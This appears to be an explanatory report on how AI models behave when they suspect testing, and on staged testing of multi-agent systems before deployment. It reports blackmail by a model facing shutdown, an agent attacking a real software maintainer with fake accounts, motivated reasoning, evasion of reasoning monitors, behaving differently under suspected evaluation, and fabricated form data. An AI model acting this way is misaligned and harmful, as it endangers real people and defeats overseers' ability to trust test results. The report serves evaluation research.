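Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gave models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

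This comparison is only correlational because the runs were grouped by what the model said, not assigned to groups by the researchers. Another difference between runs could have affected both the statement and the blackmail. Suppose the model reasons carefully in half of its runs and hastily in the other half. In the careful runs, it says "test" 80% of the time and blackmails 5% of the time, whatever it says about the setting. In the hasty runs, it says "test" 10% of the time and blackmails 60% of the time, again whatever it says. Overall, it would blackmail in 50% of the runs that it called real and 11% of those that it called a test, even though its view of the setting had no effect.

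A model already heading towards blackmail might also write that the situation is real because that fits the story. To find out whether the setting affects behaviour, researchers have to change what they tell the model and compare the results.

### The July 2026 attack and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reason to run such an experiment after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave several models internet access and a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

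In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and called the people it was targeting "personas". The attack caused no real-world harm, but tests with live connections can, and AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

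*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. In long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification.

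Given around four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked separately whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every trial, even when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

The replay is stronger evidence about cause than the blackmail comparison because the researchers chose which facts to add. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real changed its answers but did not lower its attack rate, so mistaking a real person for a simulated one cannot fully explain the attack. But the replay was itself a simulation, and the model may have doubted some of the added facts.

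Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning" and reached whichever conclusion let it finish the task. It often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Every invalid reason the researchers identified supported the view that the target was simulated.

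### Better behaviour or better guesses

The same researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether other models would launch similar attacks. The table gives results for six of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
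| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Below 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Below 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Below 10% |

The newer Claude models look far safer than Mythos 5. But the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs and much more often in the newer models' runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the models improved or only became better at recognising the test.

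Awareness of the simulation could distort the OpenAI results in the opposite direction. A model that believes no real people are involved may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. Its greater ability to carry out attacks could also explain the increase. The same study therefore has to distinguish whether a model suspects that the world is simulated, which may make it look worse, or that someone is judging its conduct, which may make it look better.

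Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, similarly said that GPT-6 Astra's awareness was high enough to make its low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, Transformer reported. OpenAI also cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The problem continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found that the new model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes that awareness harder to measure.

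Models can also mistake the real world for a test, and a model that thinks its actions have no consequences may take risks with real files and accounts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems it reached were real. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed awareness of a simulation 0.76% of the time in the company's internal deployment traffic.

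### More realistic scenarios

Removing obvious signs of a test is a sensible start. In the simulated challenges, models checked security certificates and download figures for inconsistencies, so getting these details right gives them fewer signs that they are being tested.

Making tests more realistic cannot solve the whole problem, because Mythos 5 called its targets in the July attack simulated even though the setting was real. In 12% of its later answers, it cited the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although that was the correct year.

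Tests are also harder to keep realistic with more agents. Suppose each agent has an independent 2% chance of suspecting a test, the rate at which Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test. In a group of twenty, at least one agent will then suspect it in 33% of runs (1 − 0.98²⁰) and can tell the others. Messages from simulated colleagues and customers also have to be consistent, since agents can compare them.

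### Replaying real traffic

Developers can also test a new model on tasks recorded from real use, which may look less artificial than invented ones. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, using tasks its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. The replay covered more than 54,000 tasks and produced about half as many serious warnings as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

Replaying an ordinary month of traffic can show how a new model handles ordinary work, but not how it handles a rare event such as a city-wide power cut. As with the traffic recordings described earlier, once an agent does something that isn't in the record, the team has to go back to simulating how the other participants would respond. If each action has a 1% chance of departing from the record, one agent has a 61% chance of still matching it after 50 actions (0.99⁵⁰). The chance that ten agents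 all still match it after 50 actions each is less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

### Measuring awareness

A team can search a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or ask it afterwards what the task was for. These methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked, it identified the purpose in 45% of its answers. The question itself may prompt the suspicion, and a search misses anything the model does not write down.

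Discarding the runs with signs of test awareness does not leave a fair sample, because the remaining runs may differ in other ways, such as how carefully the model reasoned. The blackmail comparison is only correlational for the same reason. A better method is to run the same scenario both with obvious signs of a test and with as few as possible, then compare the results. If they differ, the team should plan for the worse result.

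When a test involves many agents, a few that recognise it can make the whole group look stable. In the earlier stock example, swings in the stock grow when five agents with an up-to-date record place orders, but fade when only three do. If two of the five suspect a test and cautiously place no orders, the other three settle the stock and the group passes. After release, all five place orders and the swings grow. An average awareness rate would not reveal this, so the team needs to record which agents suspected a test, when, and whether they changed their orders. The team can also use a pilot to compare these results with behaviour in the real setting, although some agents may take the pilot for a test as well.

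## Moving from simulation to deployment in stages

Reid and colleagues set out four stages in 2025, from simulation to full deployment. Many engineers add another, shadow running, just before the pilot. During shadow running, the system receives live data and makes decisions but cannot act on them.

| Stage | Question | Evidence needed to pass | When to stop | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Do the systems clash in conditions the team can imagine? | Conflict rates below the limit in random runs, and an explanation for every failure a search finds | The simulator itself turns out to be wrong | Change the goals, the rules or the simulator |
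| Sandbox | Do the real software and equipment behave like the simulated versions? | Results within an agreed margin of the simulation | An action reaches the outside world | Reset the sandbox and return to simulation |
| Shadow running | Does the system decide sensibly, and in time, on live data? | Timely decisions, in conditions like those simulated | A decision takes effect | Disconnect the system, since the old process is still doing the work |
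| Pilot | Do the systems and the people around them cope at small scale? | Conflict rates below the limit with normal supervision | Danger to anyone, or too many failures to pass | Hand the work to the old process, which the team has kept ready |
| Wider release | Do the results hold as numbers grow? | Conflict rates below the limit at each size | A rate crosses its limit | Return to the last size that passed |

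The team should write down the pass marks before it sees any results, because a looming deadline makes it tempting to lower them. Reid and colleagues point out that stress testing conflicts with the developers' aim of delivering on time. They suggest that testers either work independently or be rewarded for finding faults.

The advice to investigate any disagreement between stages also applies when results are better than expected. If a pilot has far fewer conflicts than the simulation predicted, the simulator may be exaggerating them, or supervisors may be quietly preventing them.

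### Deciding without acting

Shadow running tests a system on real demand, including its odd timing and missing data, at little risk. As with a replayed recording, nothing reacts to the system's decisions, so shadow running can't reveal an oscillation or a standoff. It can still show that two systems would have claimed the same resource at the same moment.

Agents with memory need extra care in shadow mode. Suppose the retailer's inventory agent runs in shadow and orders 500 consoles. The software blocks the order, so no consoles arrive, and the next day the agent sees the same shortage and orders 500 more. The team could mistake this for panic buying. They can avoid the problem by simulating the delivery or by resetting the agent each day to match the decisions the human buyers actually made.

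### Adding a second robot fleet

Suppose a warehouse has 60 robots that carry shelves to packing tables. Its operator wants to buy 40 robots from a second supplier to take pallets to the trucks, a job forklift drivers do now. The shelf robots' goal is to keep the packers supplied, and the pallet robots' goal is to load each truck before it leaves. Both fleets will use the same aisles and crossings.

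The team counts an encounter whenever robots from different fleets claim the same crossing within ten seconds. It sets four limits:

- **Standoffs:** robots from different fleets block each other for more than 30 seconds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.
- **Lost work:** each fleet completes at least 95% of the jobs per hour that it completes without the other.
- **Spreading delays:** when one robot stops, each robot queuing behind it loses less time than the one in front.
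- **Collisions:** none.

In simulation, the team applies a safety factor of 5, which tightens the standoff limit to 1 in 5,000 encounters. It runs 100,000 encounters and allows at most 12 standoffs. A system exactly at the limit would average 20, but the team sets the threshold lower because a system over the limit could produce 20 or fewer by chance. With 12 standoffs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is just under 1 in 5,000.

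The sandbox is a closed hall with three real robots from each fleet, and the other 94 exist only in software. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for cars, which lets an organisation test scenarios that need more vehicles than it owns. Its demonstration used three real vehicles on a track. The researchers are still developing a way to measure the gap between simulation and reality.

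Real robots are slow, so the sandbox test has 10,000 encounters and uses the original limit of 1 standoff in 1,000. A fleet passes if it has at most 4 standoffs. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a standoff would give similar assurance in less time. But a fleet with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, well below the limit, would fail that shorter test 45% of the time, compared with 5% for the longer one.

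Shadow running then lasts two weeks. The new fleet's software plans routes for real pallets while people continue to move them. The team can't count standoffs, so it compares how often the software claims each crossing with how often it did so in simulation. The team investigates any crossing where the two differ by more than 20%.

The fleets pass the simulation with 8 standoffs and the sandbox with 2. But in shadow running, the software claims the crossing beside the loading dock 270 times in the hour before the trucks leave, compared with 90 in simulation. The team finds that real pallets arrive in a rush before each departure, not evenly through the day as in the simulation. The sandbox test didn't reveal this because it used the simulated schedule, so its agreement with the simulation was weaker evidence than it appeared.

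With the schedule corrected, the simulation produces 240 standoffs, twenty times the number allowed. A pallet robot enters the crossing and stops in the middle because there is a queue on the far side. It blocks a shelf robot, which is standing where the queue needs to go. The fix is a rule that no robot enters a crossing until there is space beyond it. Both suppliers have to change their software, so the team goes back to simulation and repeats every stage. This time the fleets pass, and the claims in shadow running are within 12% of the simulated figure.

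The pilot uses 5 of the 40 pallet robots. The team expects about 8,000 encounters a day after full release, so five robots should produce about 1,000 a day, or 10,000 over ten working days. To pass, the fleets must again have at most 4 standoffs. A fifth standoff therefore ends the pilot, and a collision ends it immediately. If the pilot is stopped, the pallet robots drive to parking bays and the forklift drivers, who are still on shift, take over. Encounters in the same traffic jam are not independent, so ten ordinary days are better evidence than one busy weekend with the same number of encounters.

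### What a pilot can hide

People usually watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the finished system, and Reid and colleagues warn that this extra supervision can hide poor coordination. Suppose the warehouse pilot ends with 3 standoffs, but supervisors also freed stuck robots 60 times before the 30 seconds were up. At the same rate, the full fleet would need 48 rescues a day. If each takes ten minutes, staff would spend eight hours a day freeing robots.

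Some of the robots might have freed themselves. To find out, the team can repeat the pilot with the number of supervisors it plans to have after release, and tell them to wait 30 seconds before intervening unless someone is in danger. The team should record every intervention.

A pilot also has too few robots to show some effects of scale. Encounters between a shelf robot and a pallet robot grow in proportion to the number of pallet robots, but opportunities for a jam that needs two pallet robots and one shelf robot grow faster.

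| Pallet robots | Encounters per day | Possible groups of one shelf robot and two pallet robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 11,400 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 46,800 |

The full fleet has 78 times as many of these groups as the pilot. If every group is equally likely to jam and the full fleet jams once a day, the chance of a jam during a ten-day pilot is only 12%. The team should therefore double the fleet at each step and stay at each size for at least a week and 10,000 encounters.

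Other effects have a sharp threshold. If the chargers can serve 80 robots, they will be adequate with 20 pallet robots, but with 40 the queue will keep growing. For these effects, a calculation on paper is more useful than any pilot.

### What the law requires

Regulators also combine evidence from several stages, most explicitly for driverless cars. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the two versions of these rules. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the US, China and Canada can turn into national law. UN Regulation 185 is legally binding in places where regulators approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan.

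According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. However, a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object, and it was still a draft in early December 2026 because the six months had not ended.

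Under both versions, a manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The standard is a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its virtual tools are credible. Some earlier UN rules already accept virtual tests if the manufacturer validates them against physical tests at the same facility.

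None of these accounts mentions a test in which driving systems from different manufacturers meet, but a regulator might still ask for one. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), authorities will audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which in San Francisco certainly include meeting another driverless car.

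The rules are also written for cars whose software does not learn while driving. Fixed software helps keep test results valid, although an update to another company's cars could still change the traffic around the tested car. After release, manufacturers must report events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, but it is unclear whether they would have to report incidents like Waymo's cars honking at one another in a car park.

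The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, are already in force. They include test scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in, and a procedure for assessing the credibility of virtual tests. The vehicle that cuts in does not have to run a competitor's software, so the scenario tests how one car responds to a manoeuvre rather than how two systems adapt to each other.

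*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the EU's credibility rules general and qualitative. It compares them with four other approaches and finds that all five assess standalone models, and that there is no settled method for assessing several models joined together. Two manufacturers could therefore each have a credible simulator but no accepted way to show that the simulators are credible when combined.

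Since 2022 the EU has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses in small series, subject to a limit on registrations. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the limit for automated valet parking from 24 March 2026. Like a pilot, a limit on numbers contains harm but delays the discovery of problems that arise only with many cars. Waymo's honking was one such problem, so testing whole fleets is particularly important for valet parking.

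European rules for trading algorithms come somewhat closer to testing interaction. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, requires an investment firm to test its algorithms in an environment separate from live trading and to check that they will not contribute to disorderly markets. The firm must also set limits in advance on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues, so the first live trading resembles a pilot. A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to offer their members either a realistic simulation, including disorderly conditions, or dummy securities for testing.

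A venue's simulation at least runs the algorithm alongside other traders. But the regulations do not require rival firms to run their real algorithms in the same simulation, so the other traders may be far simpler than those in the live market.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides two ways to test a system before deployment. The first is a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. Unlike an ordinary technical sandbox, it can include real-world tests. The second lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months, with one possible six-month extension. The company submits a plan for approval and generally needs participants' informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

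That last condition legally requires a way back, but it is harder to meet once other companies' agents have acted on a decision. Neither route requires different companies to test their systems together. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, so companies planning to use either route should check the current text.

### When nobody controls all the agents

The warehouse can test both fleets together in one hall even though it cannot read either supplier's code. Other owners have less power to arrange a joint test. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the rules that bind all the agents.

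Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can test the whole system. A company may wrongly think it is in this position. For example, if it designs a service agent for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, the system includes an agent that the company has never tested and does not control.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as in an online marketplace. None can copy the others' agents into its own sandbox. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared agreement should require joint tests, provide an environment for them, and let all participants see the results. Without such an arrangement, a company can only test against imitations, which may include copies of its own agent.

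A joint test should also cover reversing a deal, because neither company can undo one on its own. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The two companies could test for this by lowering the limit halfway through a practice negotiation. They could also agree on a cooling-off period and check that a person can cancel a deal within it.

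In open environments, such as the public internet, agents meet unfamiliar agents with which they share no rules. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any of these may be hostile. A team can test its own agent against a capable attacker and limit what its agent can do. A single harmful act would show that an unfamiliar agent is capable of harm, but the team can't establish that the agent is harmless, because it may be hiding something however often it behaves well.

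Test results also go out of date quickly in these environments. A booking agent might pass a test against a handful of rivals and face dozens six months later. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the tests regularly and comparing the agent with its own earlier behaviour, which gives a fixed reference as its environment changes.

An organisation chooses which tier to enter, so it can treat the tiers as further stages of release. A purchasing agent could deal first with other departments, then with suppliers who have signed an agreement, and only later with strangers.

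### Testing in the open world

A team can't bring the whole internet into a sandbox, so it may also need to run some tests outside one. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for a small number of long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, with people reading the logs closely instead of relying on a single score. Project Deal, in which agents traded employees' belongings, had much in common with this approach.

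In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, which was losing track of where it had stored some credentials. The experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied.

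The logs showed unexpected behavior that the successful outcome would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. It also handed the status checks to subagents without being asked, so the test ended up involving several agents instead of one. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so the approval was not proof of quality.

One success shows that the agent can do the task but is weak evidence of how often it will, since an agent with a 5% success rate can still succeed on its first attempt. Apple raised no objections, so Kapoor and colleagues could not see how the agent would respond to a rejection. A single submission also could not show how thousands would affect Apple's review queue. The researchers considered that risk serious enough to warn Apple four weeks before they published.

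The researchers told the agent that it was being tested. They argue that this matters little in tests of what an agent can do, because completing the task proves the ability either way. But a test for conflicting objectives measures what an agent chooses to do, so telling the agent about the test could change the result.

Real-world tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs and a monitor that flags unusual actions as they happen. They did not submit anything in their own dry runs, to avoid adding to Apple's workload.

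Open-world tests are most useful alongside simulation when each supplies what the other lacks. For instance, after finding the invented phone number in an open-world test, a team could build a sandbox with forms that ask for information the agent doesn't have, then run it 300 times to learn how often the agent makes something up and whether another company's agent accepts the answer.
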